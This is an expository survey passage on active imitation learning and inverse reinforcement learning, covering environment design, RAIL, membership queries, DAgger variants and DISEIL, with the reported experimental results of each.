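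### Changing where the expert acts

An agent can also create unusual states for the expert by changing the environment. In the small grid with a hazard above or below the path, the agent could put a chair in the centre square. A single demonstration would then show which side is dangerous, even though the agent may never meet a chair there itself.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes an expert who takes the shortest path to a square called x from anywhere on a grid. The expert may care only about x, or may also like square y a little and pass through it whenever that adds no steps. Moving the walls shows which is true. In one layout, the expert goes to y instead of x when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4. The learner now knows that y has value and roughly how it compares with x.

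Each environment rules out the reward functions under which the expert's behaviour there would have been a mistake. The reward functions that remain are those that fit every environment so far. Amin and Singh prove that a learner with complete control over where actions lead can narrow this set very quickly:

1. Put states in pairs and let the expert choose between the two states in each pair. Half the candidates for the best state drop out each time. Find the worst state in the same way.
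2. In every other state, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise.
3. If the expert gambles, the state is worth no more than the gamble. If the expert stays, it is worth at least as much. Adjust α and repeat, halving the range of possible values each time.

The learner can run these tests in many states at once, so the number of environments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the error the designer will accept. With 100 states and an error of one hundredth of the range, about 20 environments are enough. The tests recover the reward function except for its zero point and units, which don't affect any decision.

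The proof assumes that the expert never makes a mistake and reveals what they would do in every state, and that the learner can make any action lead anywhere. Amin and Singh call this much control unrealistic, so they also consider a learner that must choose from a fixed set of environments. They propose picking the environment guaranteed to rule out the most reward functions, however the expert behaves. On a 10-by-10 grid where the highest reward was 10, the best result from any single environment was still off by more than 5 for at least one square.

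A later result by Amin and colleagues needs only one environment. They vary a task-specific reward that the agent knows and observe the expert's choices. For example, offering a driver different sums to use a road they dislike shows how much money just makes up for the dislike. If somebody else chooses the tasks, the agent may never learn the full reward function, but there is still a limit on how many times it can surprise the expert by acting badly.

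### Which environment is worth setting up?

In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022), the agent asks for a demonstration in the environment where it would do worst given what it knows. For each available environment, it finds the policy with the lowest average regret over the reward functions it still considers possible. It then chooses the environment where this lowest average regret is greatest.

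The average regret is closely related to the value of a question. In the building with the wet floor, the best policy without asking is worth 5, and a robot that knew the expert's wishes would expect 8.5. The average regret is therefore 3.5, the same as the value of the question. In a building where every floor is dry, the average regret would be zero, and the robot would not ask for a demonstration.

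The researchers tested this on a maze with three goals and several strips of lava. The learner could move the walls and saw two demonstrations in each maze. After three mazes it had chosen itself, it had found all three goals and the lava strips. A learner that watched the expert in the same maze every time found only the nearest goal, since the expert had no reason to visit the others. Using random mazes also failed, partly because some of them blocked the way to every goal.

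The benefit of choosing was less clear with simulated robots. Each learner received 50 demonstrations and then acted in 10 new environments, such as ones with different gravity. A score of 100 meant it did as well as the expert, and a score of 0 meant it did no better than random actions.

| Task | Environments chosen by regret | Random environments | One environment | Behaviour cloning in one environment |
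|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 | 22 |
| Hopper (a hopping leg) | 52 | 56 | 34 | −6 |
| HalfCheetah (a running robot) | 35 | 40 | 16 | −14 |
| Swimmer (a swimming robot) | 69 | 53 | 44 | 130 |

Learning a reward from several environments usually beat learning it from one. But the differences in results between chosen and random environments were small compared with the variation between runs. For the swimmer, plain behaviour cloning was best by a wide margin, because the expert's movements still worked when gravity or the robot's body changed.

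Two of the same researchers have since worked on a method with a mathematical guarantee. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) have the agent start with a warm-up, requesting demonstrations in each available environment in turn. Once its estimate of the reward is good enough to guide its choices, the agent picks the environment where a demonstration would most reduce the remaining uncertainty. From then on, the guaranteed limit on its worst loss in any of the environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. This rate doesn't depend on the number of environments, so including many nearly identical ones doesn't slow the improvement after the warm-up.

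On a set of 100 random mazes, an agent that skipped the warm-up did as well with 20 demonstrations as an agent that took the mazes in turn did with 100. The version with the warm-up, which the guarantee requires, caught up after about 60. In another experiment, with artificial environments that differed unevenly, each method learned from 100 demonstrations and was then tested on 1,000 new environments. The worst loss was about 0.13 for the agent without a warm-up, 0.17 for the earlier regret-based method and 0.20 for taking environments in turn. When the training environments were all about equally different, choosing among them made little difference.

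The new method often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. Kleine Buening and colleagues had regarded such mazes as useless. In the later experiments, the expert was a program that moves at random when its choices make no difference, so its wandering showed that no square within reach was better than another. A person in the same maze might stop instead of wandering. Villin and colleagues prove that the possible loss grows in proportion to how far the expert falls short of the assumed model.

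Even with a perfect expert, the agent can learn from demonstrations only the preferences that affect what the expert does in the available environments. If all of them have dry floors, demonstrations won't show how the expert feels about wet ones. The agent could still find out with an action query, because it can describe a wet floor to the expert even if none of the environments has one.

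## When is a question about an unlikely state wasted?

An agent that can ask an expert about an unlikely state, such as a wet floor, can also ask about one where the answer is useless, such as a bicycle about to hit the ground. Once a bicycle has tipped far enough, it will fall whatever the rider does, so knowing what the expert would do then doesn't help anyone to ride. *Active Imitation Learning* (Judah, Fern and colleagues, 2014) found that an agent can use almost all its questions on such moments if it ignores which states matter.

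In one experiment, an agent had to keep a simulated bicycle upright for 1,000 steps by turning the handlebars or shifting the rider's weight. After a fall, the bicycle stayed on the ground until the run ended. The expert was a hand-written program that could balance for up to 26,000 steps, so a recording of its riding would contain hardly any falls. An agent that asks wherever it is most uncertain tends to pick states it has no examples of, which here are mostly falls.

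In the jail, questions were wasted because the expert chose at random, so no answer could reduce the agent's uncertainty. The bicycle program always gives the same answer in the same state, so each answer does make the agent more certain, but only about what the program does during a crash. Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty therefore doesn't keep the agent from wasting questions here.

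### The agent doesn't know which states are relevant

In ordinary active learning, the learner starts with a large collection of unlabelled examples. For example, someone who wants a program to sort photographs can easily gather thousands of them, and the program picks a few for a person to label. The program can also learn from the collection which kinds of photograph are common.

For an agent that copies an expert, the equivalent would be a collection of the states that the expert's policy visits. But the agent is still trying to learn that policy, so to obtain a single state from step 500 of the expert's run, it would have to ask the expert for every action leading up to it. Building the collection would use more answers than the agent could save by choosing from it well.

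This is why Judah and colleagues let the agent ask about states from its own simulated runs, which require no work from the expert. The simulator has to generate the states that actions lead to, but it doesn't have to supply rewards.

They first applied this to a method by Ross and Bagnell that trains a separate policy for every time step. The agent learns what to do at step 1, simulates that step to see which states follow, learns what to do in those, and so on. For the bicycle, this would mean training 1,000 policies, and the agent would have none for step 1,001. Their own algorithm, RAIL (Reduction-based Active Imitation Learning), trains one policy for all steps:

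1. Start with any policy.
2. Run it in the simulator many times, for T steps each, and collect the states it visits.
3. Give these states to an ordinary active learning method. It asks the expert about some of them and trains a new policy, whose error rate over the collected states is at most ε.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new policy. After T rounds, keep the last one.

At first, the collected states may be very different from the expert's. But every run begins in the same range of starting states, whoever is in control, so after one round the policy should get the first action right. It then reaches the same second states as the expert, and the next round can teach it what to do there. With each round, the agent behaves like the expert for at least one more step.

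### What RAIL guarantees

Suppose each step carries a reward between 0 and 1. Judah and colleagues prove that the final policy's regret is at most εT³, as follows:

1. The error rate ε is an average over T steps. In the worst case, all the errors fall on one step, so the chance of a wrong first action after round 1 can be as high as Tε.
2. Each further round extends the stretch of agreement by a step, and lowers the probability of agreement by at most another Tε.
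3. After T rounds, the chance that the agent departs from the expert anywhere in the run is therefore at most T²ε.
4. A run in which it departs loses at most T, which gives εT³.

This is worse by a factor of T than the T²ε bound for behaviour cloning. RAIL needs a lower error rate to guarantee the same regret, so it does better than behaviour cloning only if choosing the questions lets it reach low error rates with few of them.

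An agent sometimes needs far fewer examples if it can choose which states to ask about. Suppose it has to find a cut-off on a scale from 0 to 1, above which the expert steers left. It needs about 1,000 random examples to find the cut-off to within 0.001, because few of them land nearby. If it can choose, it asks about the midpoint of the scale, then the midpoint of the half that contains the cut-off, and so on, and needs only about 10 examples.

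Let ρ be the regret the designer will accept. The table shows how the number of answers grows, with an example for T = 1,000 and ρ = 10. The formulas leave out constant factors, so only the rough proportions are meaningful.

| Method | Order of the number of answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Passive learning | T³/ρ | 100 million |
| RAIL, if choosing questions brings the full saving | T · log(T³/ρ) | 18,000 |
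| RAIL, if choosing questions saves nothing | T⁴/ρ | 100 billion |

The full saving depends on four conditions. The expert must always take the same action in the same state, and some policy the agent could learn must match the expert exactly. The set of learnable policies must not be too flexible. As the agent rules out bad policies, the states on which the remaining ones disagree must become correspondingly rare among the states that each of its intermediate policies visits.

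If no learnable policy matches the expert, the guaranteed limit on regret becomes (ε* + ε)T³, where ε* is the best learnable policy's error rate on the least favourable set of states. Regret can't exceed 1,000 in a run of 1,000 steps anyway, so the guarantee is useful there only if the two error rates add up to less than one in a million. In the worst case, RAIL asks up to T times as many questions as passive learning. Judah and colleagues left open whether another algorithm could reduce the number of questions without this risk, and later theoretical work has returned to the comparison.

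### One question at a time

RAIL as they analysed it would be a poor program to run. It throws away its old answers at the start of each round, and in early rounds it asks many questions about states that only a bad policy reaches. For practical use, they designed a version called RAIL-DA (for "data aggregation"), which keeps every answer and asks one question per round:

1. Train five policies, each on a different random resample of the answers so far.
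2. Run all five in the simulator and pool the states they visit.
3. Have a committee of five policies, trained in the same way, vote on the action in each pooled state. Measure their disagreement by the entropy of the votes.
4. Estimate how common each state is from how many pooled states lie close to it.
5. Multiply disagreement by frequency, and ask the expert about the state with the highest product.

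Suppose the committee splits 3–2 on what to do in a steep lean that makes up 1% of the pool, and 4–1 on a slight wobble that makes up 5%. The entropies are 0.97 and 0.72 bits, and multiplying each by its state's share of the pool gives 0.0097 and 0.036. The agent asks about the wobble, although the committee is less divided there.

Under this rule, falls might dominate the pool, because early policies fall off quickly and then lie on the ground for the rest of the run. Using several policies helps because they all start upright but go wrong in different ways, so every run includes the states near the start but may end in states that no other run reaches.

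The number of questions per round mattered a great deal. On the bicycle, the agent reached the expert's level after just over 50 answers when it asked one question at a time. When it asked 100 questions before updating the pool, it learned almost nothing from the first 100, and its riding got worse. The agent used the same weights for every state, so fitting the expert's actions during falls probably worsened its actions while upright.

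### The experiments

Judah and colleagues compared RAIL-DA with a passive learner, which received the expert's actions in order from the start of a run, and with two learners that treated all possible states as equally relevant. One of these asked about random states, and the other asked about the states where its committee disagreed most. The expert in every task was a program.

| Task | RAIL-DA | Passive learning | Questions spread over all states |
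|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) | Matched the expert after 30–35 answers | Came close after 100 | Poor |
| Bicycle | Matched the expert after just over 50 answers | Slower | Very poor |
| Wargus (a battle between two groups of five units) | Kept improving | Stopped improving after about 20 answers | Not tested |
| Motorway driving | Best, or level with the best | Worse | Good, and about equal to RAIL-DA when using a committee |
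| Predicting the pronunciation of words, letter by letter | Best | Slower | Good, but behind RAIL-DA |

On the bicycle task, the learners that spread their questions over all states asked almost exclusively about bicycles that had fallen or could not recover. They had a similar problem with the cart-pole, partly because the researchers let runs continue to 5,000 steps, even with the pole lying flat or the cart out of bounds. A run normally ends when the pole drops, so this change added many useless states to ask about. The change is defensible, since a real robot still exists after it has failed.

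The researchers also tested RAIL-DA without the weighting by frequency, so that it asked about whichever simulated state the committee disagreed on most. This version did worse than the weighted one on the cart-pole, the bicycle and Wargus. On those tasks, then, the agent had to favour the states that came up often as well as draw its questions from its own simulated runs.

A common state may not be worth asking about. The cart-pole expert pushes one way if the pole is swinging left and the other way if it is swinging right. Many of the passive learner's examples showed a pole clearly swinging one way, where the correct push was already obvious, whereas RAIL-DA mostly asked about poles that were hardly moving. In Wargus, the passive learner learned a lot from the opening of each battle and little from the rest of the expert's run.

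Chernova and Veloso's method, in which the agent asks only when it is unsure what to do in its current state, matched RAIL-DA in Wargus. On the cart-pole, the agent also learned quickly, but it became confident too early, stopped asking and never reached the expert's level. It did better with more initial examples, which Judah and colleagues had kept to a minimum.

### Why the driving task was different

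In Cohn and colleagues' motorway simulator, the agent learned more from even random questions than from the expert's own runs. Judah and colleagues explain that the expert's action is informative in most traffic situations, including ones the expert would rarely be in.

The agent's description of the road probably helped. It used 68 yes-or-no features, such as whether the car was tailgating another and whether changing lanes would lead to a collision within a certain time. These features mean the same thing in light traffic and in an improbable jam, so an answer about the jam adjusted weights the agent also used on an ordinary stretch of road.

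This suggests how to reconcile the bicycle results with the case for asking about hypothetical states. RAIL-DA accounts for how often the agent would visit the state in the question, while Expected Myopic Gain accounts for how often the agent would face the decisions that the answer changes, wherever those decisions arise. In Puddle World, Expected Myopic Gain also favoured questions about squares near the start when only those squares mattered.

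A question about an unlikely state is usually wasted if the agent only copies actions, because the answer mainly changes what it does in that state and in similar ones. An agent that infers a reward function and can plan may also change its behaviour elsewhere. If it learns that the expert objects to wet floors, it can work out that it should take another route several turns earlier. An agent that copies actions cannot work backwards like this, so it would need to ask what to do at that earlier turn.

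In a single fixed building, the copier needs no extra questions at the turning, because one answer is enough to determine which way to go. The reward learner has an advantage when there are many turnings or the layout changes, because one preference can then determine many decisions.

| State in the question | Agent that copies actions | Agent that infers a reward and plans |
|---|---|---|
| The expert often visits it, and the right action is unclear | Useful | Useful |
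| The expert often visits it, but the right action is already clear | Little use | Little use, unless the answer bears on a decision elsewhere |
| The expert avoids it, but would have a reason for acting one way there | Useful if the agent's mistakes lead there, or if similar features decide the action elsewhere | Useful if the same preference affects a decision the agent may face |
| No action makes any difference | Useless, and possibly harmful | Useless |

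A fallen bicycle belongs in the last row and a wet floor in the row above it. Both are unlikely when the expert is in control, but the expert's choice reveals a preference only on the wet floor.

Judah and colleagues had good reasons to copy actions anyway. Inferring a reward requires an accurate model of the task and a planner that can handle it, and they had neither for a game as large as Wargus. RAIL-DA needs only a simulator that can run a policy.

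A copier that weights its questions by frequency can't tell whether a mistake in a rare state would be minor or disastrous. Suppose its committee is equally divided about two states. One makes up 5% of the simulated steps, and a mistake there lowers the reward by 1. The other makes up 0.1%, and a mistake there lowers the reward by 1,000. RAIL-DA would rate the common state 50 times higher, although mistakes in the rare one would do 20 times as much damage on average. The agent would need some knowledge of the rewards to recognize this. A designer who expects such states could add them to the pool by hand, or use a method that looks for them, such as ReQueST.

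### Questions that nobody can answer

In the cases so far, the expert could always give an answer, even if it was useless. A human expert may not be able to, because a state the agent invents can be impossible or unrecognisable. Active learning researchers met this problem well before anyone applied active learning to robots.

A membership query is a question about an example that the learner has made up. In theory, such queries can greatly reduce the number of questions a learner needs to ask. Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, describe a learner that has to find a straight line separating "yes" points from "no" points. Suppose the available points lie along a curve, and the line separates just one of them from the rest. A learner that can ask only about those points may have to try nearly all of them. If it can also ask about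 places off the curve, it can find the line by something like repeated halving. Doubling the number of points then adds only a few questions, while a learner limited to the available points may need about twice as many.

Asking about made-up examples doesn't always help. If only numbers in some tiny interval count as "yes", a learner has to search for the interval whether or not it can make up its own examples.

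The method also depends on correct answers. Baum and Lang, in *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*, tested it with a program that always answered correctly. Their learner took one "yes" example and one "no" example, asked about the point midway between them, and kept halving the gap until it located the boundary. Once it had found enough points on the boundary, it could calculate the whole boundary. By repeating this for many boundaries, it reconstructed artificial neural networks to 99% accuracy in an hour and a half. Ordinary training on examples ran for 150 hours on the same networks and fitted only 90% of the examples.

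In 1992, Baum and Lang tried the idea on people, using images of handwritten digits. The learner started with one image of each of two digits, such as a 4 and a 7, and needed to find where one turned into the other. Baum and Lang expected people to make mistakes if the computer showed them one blend after another to label, so they let each person move through the blends with a mouse and click on one that seemed "right at the edge of recognizability". *Learning Using Local Membership Queries* (Bary, 2015) describes the experiment in detail.

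The learner did worse than three standard methods that used additional real digits. It also did significantly worse than a rule that ignored the people and put the boundary halfway between the two starting images. Only a boundary at a random angle through the midpoint was worse. The people's answers had therefore hurt the learner's performance overall, and Baum and Lang concluded that the question was beyond what people can judge.

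Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997) say in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* that people gave very inconsistent answers when asked about a blur between a 5 and a 7. They consider this normal because psychologists have found that people are seldom consistent about exactly where a concept ends.

Bary thinks many researchers went too far in taking the experiment as evidence that invented questions don't work in practice. Finding the edge between two digits is an unnatural task, and other questions might have suited people better. The learner also didn't use further real examples, which it could have combined with the answers.

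The objection matters less when no person has to recognise anything. *Near-Optimal Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis in the Noisy Setting* (2016) lists automated science and robotics among the fields where invented questions are appropriate. A laboratory robot can mix chemicals in proportions that no chemist has tried, and the experiment will still have a result.

### Making the questions answerable

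The most common remedy is to ask only about real examples. RAIL comes close to this because all its questions come from simulated runs, so the states are possible if the simulator is accurate. Judah and colleagues didn't test questions about arbitrary states in Wargus, because they found it hard to define which battlefield arrangements were feasible. Defining feasible states is easier for motorway traffic, where almost any arrangement of cars in lanes makes sense. It is even harder than in Wargus when a robot sees through cameras, because an arbitrary image is just noise.

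A learner can also make small changes to real examples. Bary studied learners that change one feature at a time, for instance one word in a sentence, in the hope that the result still looks natural. Bary proved that, under certain assumptions, this is more powerful than using real examples alone for one kind of rule. For a robot, the equivalent might be moving one plate in a recorded kitchen scene.

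Programs that generate realistic images or text allow larger changes. According to the survey *Active learning for data streams* (2023), they can produce varied, high-quality examples for a person to label. In *Active Learning via Membership Query Synthesis for Semi-supervised Sentence Classification*, Schumann and Rehbein (2019) used such a program to generate sentences about films. An annotator marked each sentence as positive or negative, or skipped it, without knowing where it came from.

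| Source of the sentences | Skipped | Median time per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, two methods | 21% and 28% | 1.9 and 1.4 seconds |
| Real, chosen at random | 37% | 4.1 seconds |
| Real, chosen by three active methods | 34–39% | 4.1–4.2 seconds |

The invented sentences were about half as long, which partly explains the speed. Real sentences gave the best results per question, but invented ones gave better results per hour of the annotator's time. The only annotator was one of the authors. Still, the experiment shows that a person can answer invented questions easily if the generator is good enough. But a question can be useless even when its picture is convincing, as with a perfectly realistic image of a bicycle halfway to the ground.

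Finally, the learner can let people decline to answer. Angluin and colleagues studied learners that accept "I don't know" as a reply. They reason that if a person can't tell whether a blur is a 5 or a 7, it doesn't matter how the finished program classifies it. They also prove that a learner that can handle a limited number of wrong answers can be adapted to handle the same number of "I don't know" replies, and that in some cases wrong answers require vastly more questions. An expert who is unsure should therefore say so. Some people may be able to answer later. *Active Learning with Oracle Epiphany* analyses experts who decline difficult questions until they have seen enough cases to decide, and finds that a learner can still succeed, though it needs extra questions, and how many depends on how long the experts take.

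An expert's "I don't know" is a bigger problem for an agent that acts than for a program that sorts digits. Nobody needs the program to classify a blur, but a robot that reaches a state its expert couldn't judge still has to do something.

Judah and colleagues suggest letting the expert call a question "bad" if it is about a state the expert would rarely or never be in. The expert would then not have to choose between actions when a crash is unavoidable, and the agent could treat the reply as a sign to avoid that state. They had already used such replies to choose better questions, but not yet to improve the policy itself. The agent would still have to find out why the expert rejected the question, because an expert might also reject one about a wet floor that the robot will someday have to cross.

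## Should the agent wait until it is in trouble, or specify the demonstration it wants?

Most robots that ask for help start a task, get into difficulty and then call an expert. Because they ask only about states they have reached, the expert never has to judge an impossible scene. However, the situations the expert sees depend on chance, and the mistake that caused the trouble may have happened some time before the call. Alternatively, the agent can review its failures first, then specify what it wants to be shown and from which arrangement of objects.

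### DAgger

DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", is the simplest way to ask about states the agent reaches. Ross and colleagues describe the following loop:

1. Train a policy on the expert's own runs.
2. Let the policy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Have the expert name the right action in each of those states.
4. Add these answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy on everything, and return to step 2.
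5. After a set number of rounds, keep the policy that does best in a test.

The expert can also control some of the steps in the early rounds, because a bad policy reaches many states that a better one would never reach.

The loop collects expert actions for the states that the learner's own mistakes lead to, which a fixed recording lacks. Ross and colleagues prove that after roughly uT rounds, at least one of the policies meets the uTε bound on extra cost described earlier, to within a constant. ε is the error rate of the best single policy on the states collected in all the rounds. If even an expert can't recover from a mistake, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than the one for behaviour cloning.

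One experiment with DAgger used a racing game in which a kart can fall off a track floating in space. A person supplied the right steering for each image. An agent trained only to copy the person's own laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no examples of how to recover. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds of one lap each, and never fell after 15.

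In another game, Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. A policy trained on the expert's runs often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert had never been in that position. DAgger's policies got stuck in the same places in early rounds, but the expert supplied the right action there, and they learned to get free.

The drawback is that the expert has to label everything, and a single lap of the kart track produced about 1,000 images. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) add in *ThriftyDAgger* that people may answer unreliably when the robot reaches states they would never get into themselves, because it is hard to judge the right action without taking the controls. Later methods therefore let the expert take over for a while and try to limit how often that happens.

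### Rules for calling the expert

Chernova and Veloso's agent pauses and asks when it is unsure of its next action. A state may be unfamiliar, or it may be ambiguous because the demonstrations show different actions in states that look alike. The agent needs a separate test for each case. If the demonstrations form a ring around an empty region, many programs that learn to choose actions would be most confident in the middle, where they have no examples. So besides checking its confidence, the agent measures the distance to its nearest demonstration, and it asks if this is more than three times the average distance between neighbouring demonstrations.

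An agent can still become confident too early and stop asking, as this one did when Judah and colleagues tested it on the cart-pole. Chernova and Veloso expected some such mistakes, because a half-trained policy can generalise too far, so they let the teacher step in after a wrong action and show the right one. This works only if the teacher is watching, which the confidence test was supposed to make less necessary. The method also assumes that the agent can pause, which a car in moving traffic can't do.

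A fixed confidence threshold is hard to set because the agent's uncertainty keeps changing as it learns. In *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration* (Chen, Tangkaratt and colleagues, 2018), the agent instead asks for a demonstration when it is more uncertain about its current state than it was about a chosen share of recent states. An agent set to ask about the most uncertain tenth will keep asking on roughly a tenth of its steps until its allowance runs out. This prevents it from stopping too early, but it also means the agent keeps asking after it has learned the task.

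Another common signal is disagreement within a committee of policies like the one in RAIL-DA. The robot asks for help when the policies propose widely different actions, which picks out states unlike the demonstrations. Hoque and colleagues argue that this signal misses familiar states that demand precision, such as bringing a spoon close to someone's mouth. The policies may all propose similar actions there, but a small error still matters.

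Their own method, ThriftyDAgger, therefore calls the expert if a state is either novel or risky. Novelty is the disagreement among the policies. Risk is

Risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a)

where Q(s, a) is an estimate of the probability that the robot will reach its goal after taking action *a* in state *s*, discounted so that reaching it later counts for less. The robot learns this estimate from its own runs and the expert's.

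The supervisor only has to set the share of time steps at which the robot may ask, and the robot works out the thresholds. If the share is 1%, the robot sets each threshold at the level that 1% of the states it has visited would exceed. Since either signal is enough to trigger a request, it would have asked in between 1% and 2% of those states. The robot takes back control only when its own action is close to the expert's and the risk is below the middle of the range it has seen. This stricter test makes each takeover by the expert longer but prevents control from switching rapidly back and forth.

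Hoque and colleagues tested the method on a simulated peg-insertion task and on a physical robot that routed a cable. The trained robot succeeded every time on both tasks when it could still call for a person's help, but it could do worse alone.

*Diff-DAgger* (2024) uses a policy's training loss to decide when the robot should call for help. It applies to diffusion policies, which many current robots use. A diffusion policy produces an action by starting from random numbers and removing noise in steps. During training, the computer adds noise to an expert's action, and the policy learns to predict the added noise. The training loss measures the error in that prediction, and it is low for the kinds of state and action the policy has practised on. *Diff-DAgger* computes the same loss while the robot is working, and the robot calls for help if the loss stays above a threshold for several steps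 in a row. The threshold is a high value from the range of losses seen in training. The method doesn't need a second policy, because it gets the loss from the one controlling the robot.

All these rules rely on the agent's own estimate of how well it is doing. If the estimate is wrong, the agent can make a confident mistake without asking for help.

### Leaving the decision to a person

A person watching the robot can take over without being called. Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026), in *I3L*, tested this on physical robots. Their operator held a pair of motorised arms that copied the robot's planned movements. Touching a grip gave the operator control of the whole robot, and letting go returned control to the policy.

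The researchers began with policies that rarely finished their tasks. They then added either 100 complete demonstrations or 100 runs in which the operator stepped in when the robot was going wrong. They collected the corrected runs in four rounds of 25 and retrained the policy after each round. They added only the parts under human control to the training data, so a corrected run contributed less data than a full demonstration.

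| Task | Success at the start | After 100 more demonstrations | After 100 corrected runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanging a mug | 24% | 68% | 92% |
| Inserting a peg | 28% | 48% | 92% |
| Preparing breakfast bowls | 4% | 76% | 96% |
| Boxing books | 12% | 52% | 92% |
| Making microwave popcorn | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| Turning on a radio | 24% | 56% | 96% |
| Picking and placing strawberries (simulated) | 53% | 56% | 93% |
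| Opening a fridge and picking up a radio (simulated) | 40% | 30% | 90% |

On the six physical tasks, average success rose from 19% to 63% with more demonstrations and to 95% with corrections. Each figure for a physical task comes from only 25 test runs, but corrections worked better than more demonstrations on every task, mostly by a large margin.

As the policy improved, the operator intervened in different parts of the task. When preparing breakfast, the robot soon managed the drawer without help, but still needed help picking up a small second slice of bread. The time per run under human control fell by 72% between the first round and the fourth. The operator still had to watch the rest of each run, but Ai and colleagues did not measure that time.

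They also tested two explanations for the gain in simulation. Updating the policy between rounds helped by only 4 points on one task and 10 on the other, compared with collecting all 100 corrected runs from the original policy. Leaving the robot's own actions out of the training data mattered much more on one task. When the strawberry-picking policy trained on everything in the corrected runs, including the robot's mistakes, it succeeded only 11% of the time.

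Other recent experiments on physical robots also found gains, though their sizes varied widely. *RoboFailAtlas* (2026) gave two policies equal amounts of extra expert action. One learned from demonstrations with normal starts, and the other from demonstrations in which an operator finished the task after a missed grasp, a dropped object or a poor placement. The second policy did 7 points better on average over two block-moving tasks. In *DexHiL* (2026), takeovers of a robot arm and hand raised success by an average of 25% over training on a fixed set of recordings. *FlowDAgger* (2026) used only 5 to 20 runs with takeovers per task and raised success on all eight tasks, by 10 to 67 percentage points. The largest rise was in packing a toolbox, from 13% to 80% after ten runs.

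A takeover can be a bad example. *ROVE* (2026) treats takeovers of humanoid robots as a mixture of good and bad examples, because the robots are hard to control. Under *RaC*'s (2025) rules, operators first bring the robot back to a familiar state, then show it how to do the part that went wrong, and then end the run. If the run continued, the robot would practise the later parts from states it had reached only with a person's help.

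These studies are strong evidence that demonstrations should start where the robot gets into trouble. They provide less evidence about whether a robot can find those places by itself, because a person decided when to step in.

### What the agent learns by asking late

An agent that waits until it is in trouble to ask for help may learn mostly how to recover. Hou, Hindriks and colleagues (2024), in *Give Me an Example Like This*, compared two agents that learned to steer around obstacles from both rewards and demonstrations. One handed over control when it was uncertain, and the expert showed it the next few steps. The other finished each run by itself, then calculated how far off its reward predictions had been along the way. It asked for a whole demonstration from the starting point of the recent run with the largest errors.

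The first agent used most of its demonstrations to learn how to escape from dead ends, while the second learned to avoid them. When the expert was a planning program, the second agent reached expert level on the easiest of three tasks after about 40,000 steps of practice, and the first took 80,000. Only the second agent reached expert level on the two harder tasks. The second agent also learned faster on the easiest task when 18 people gave the demonstrations.

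People who train robots often choose what to demonstrate without any request from the robot. *Compliant Residual DAgger* (2025) distinguishes taking over during a run from watching the robot fail and recording new demonstrations afterwards. A person who records demonstrations afterwards has seen several failures and can choose which one to address. The methods below let the agent make that choice.

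### DISEIL: turning failures into a request

*DISEIL* separates three decisions about each demonstration: when to call the expert, which failure to correct, and where the demonstration should start. The rules described above decide only when to call, so the demonstration addresses whichever failure triggered the call and starts wherever the robot is. This does little harm when there are many demonstrations, because the robot will eventually have called about every weakness, but when there are few, it may use most of them on one common mistake.

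The method leaves the first decision to the rule from Diff-DAgger and works on the other two. In each round, the robot practises alone in a simulator, and then the system goes through four stages:

1. **Describe each failure.** It finds the first moment in the failed run at which the policy's loss stayed high. It records six numbers about that moment. For a pushing task, these give the position and direction of the object, the distance to the gripper and how much of the run had passed.
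2. **Group the failures.** A standard clustering program sorts similar ones together, into at most six groups.
3. **Choose a group.** Only the largest group and those with at most one failure fewer are eligible. Among these, it picks the one with the highest losses, after marking down groups that resemble failures it has already dealt with.
4. **Write the request.** A language model reads descriptions of up to three failures from the group and proposes a starting arrangement. This may be the moment at which one of the runs went wrong, or a new arrangement based on several of them.

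Suppose a robot fails 15 practice runs at loading a dishwasher. Seven failures begin with the plate near the edge of the counter, six with the plate turned sideways, and two with the rack half closed. The last two have the highest losses, but the system ignores them for now so that it doesn't use up a demonstration on a rare accident. The system then chooses between the first two groups. If it picks the sideways plates, it might request a demonstration that starts with the plate at an angle midway between those in two of the failures, a state the robot has never been in.

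An invented arrangement may be impossible, so the system checks it before anyone spends time on it. The objects must be inside the workspace and within the robot's reach, and a path to the goal must exist. The current policy must also fail from that arrangement, since a demonstration of something it can already do would teach it little. If a proposal fails a check, the language model receives the reason and tries again. After five failed attempts, the system falls back on a recorded failure it hasn't used yet.

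The researchers compared the method with rules that decide only when to ask. They used five simulated tasks and gave the policy either exact positions or camera images, which made ten settings. Every method could request 20 demonstrations. The table gives success rates in percent on new starting states.

| Task and input | At the start | Ensemble disagreement | Novelty or risk (ThriftyDAgger) | Diffusion loss (Diff-DAgger) | DISEIL |
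|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, positions | 48.9 | 86.2 | 86.8 | – | 92.4 |
| Grid, images | 47.0 | 88.8 | 88.7 | – | 91.3 |
| Pushing a block, positions | 46.2 | 85.9 | 83.2 | 94.1 | 96.1 |
| Pushing a block, images | 43.3 | 83.2 | 79.3 | 89.0 | 92.6 |
| Lifting a cube, positions | 67.2 | 99.2 | 100 | 99.2 | 100 |
| Lifting a cube, images | 66.4 | 98.8 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 100 |
| Wiping, positions | 47.7 | 86.8 | 89.0 | 90.4 | 93.1 |
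| Wiping, images | 45.2 | 84.4 | 69.2 | 88.6 | 92.3 |
| Opening a door, positions | 56.8 | 88.8 | 89.6 | 93.2 | 96.6 |
| Opening a door, images | 43.1 | 83.0 | 82.8 | 84.2 | 88.6 |

*DISEIL* had the highest average in all ten settings, with one tie. Its lead over the best rival in each setting averaged 2.8 percentage points and ranged from 0 to 5.6. Many of these leads are small enough to be luck, since each figure for a robot task averages only five repetitions. The method's consistency across all ten settings is better evidence than its result in any one of them.

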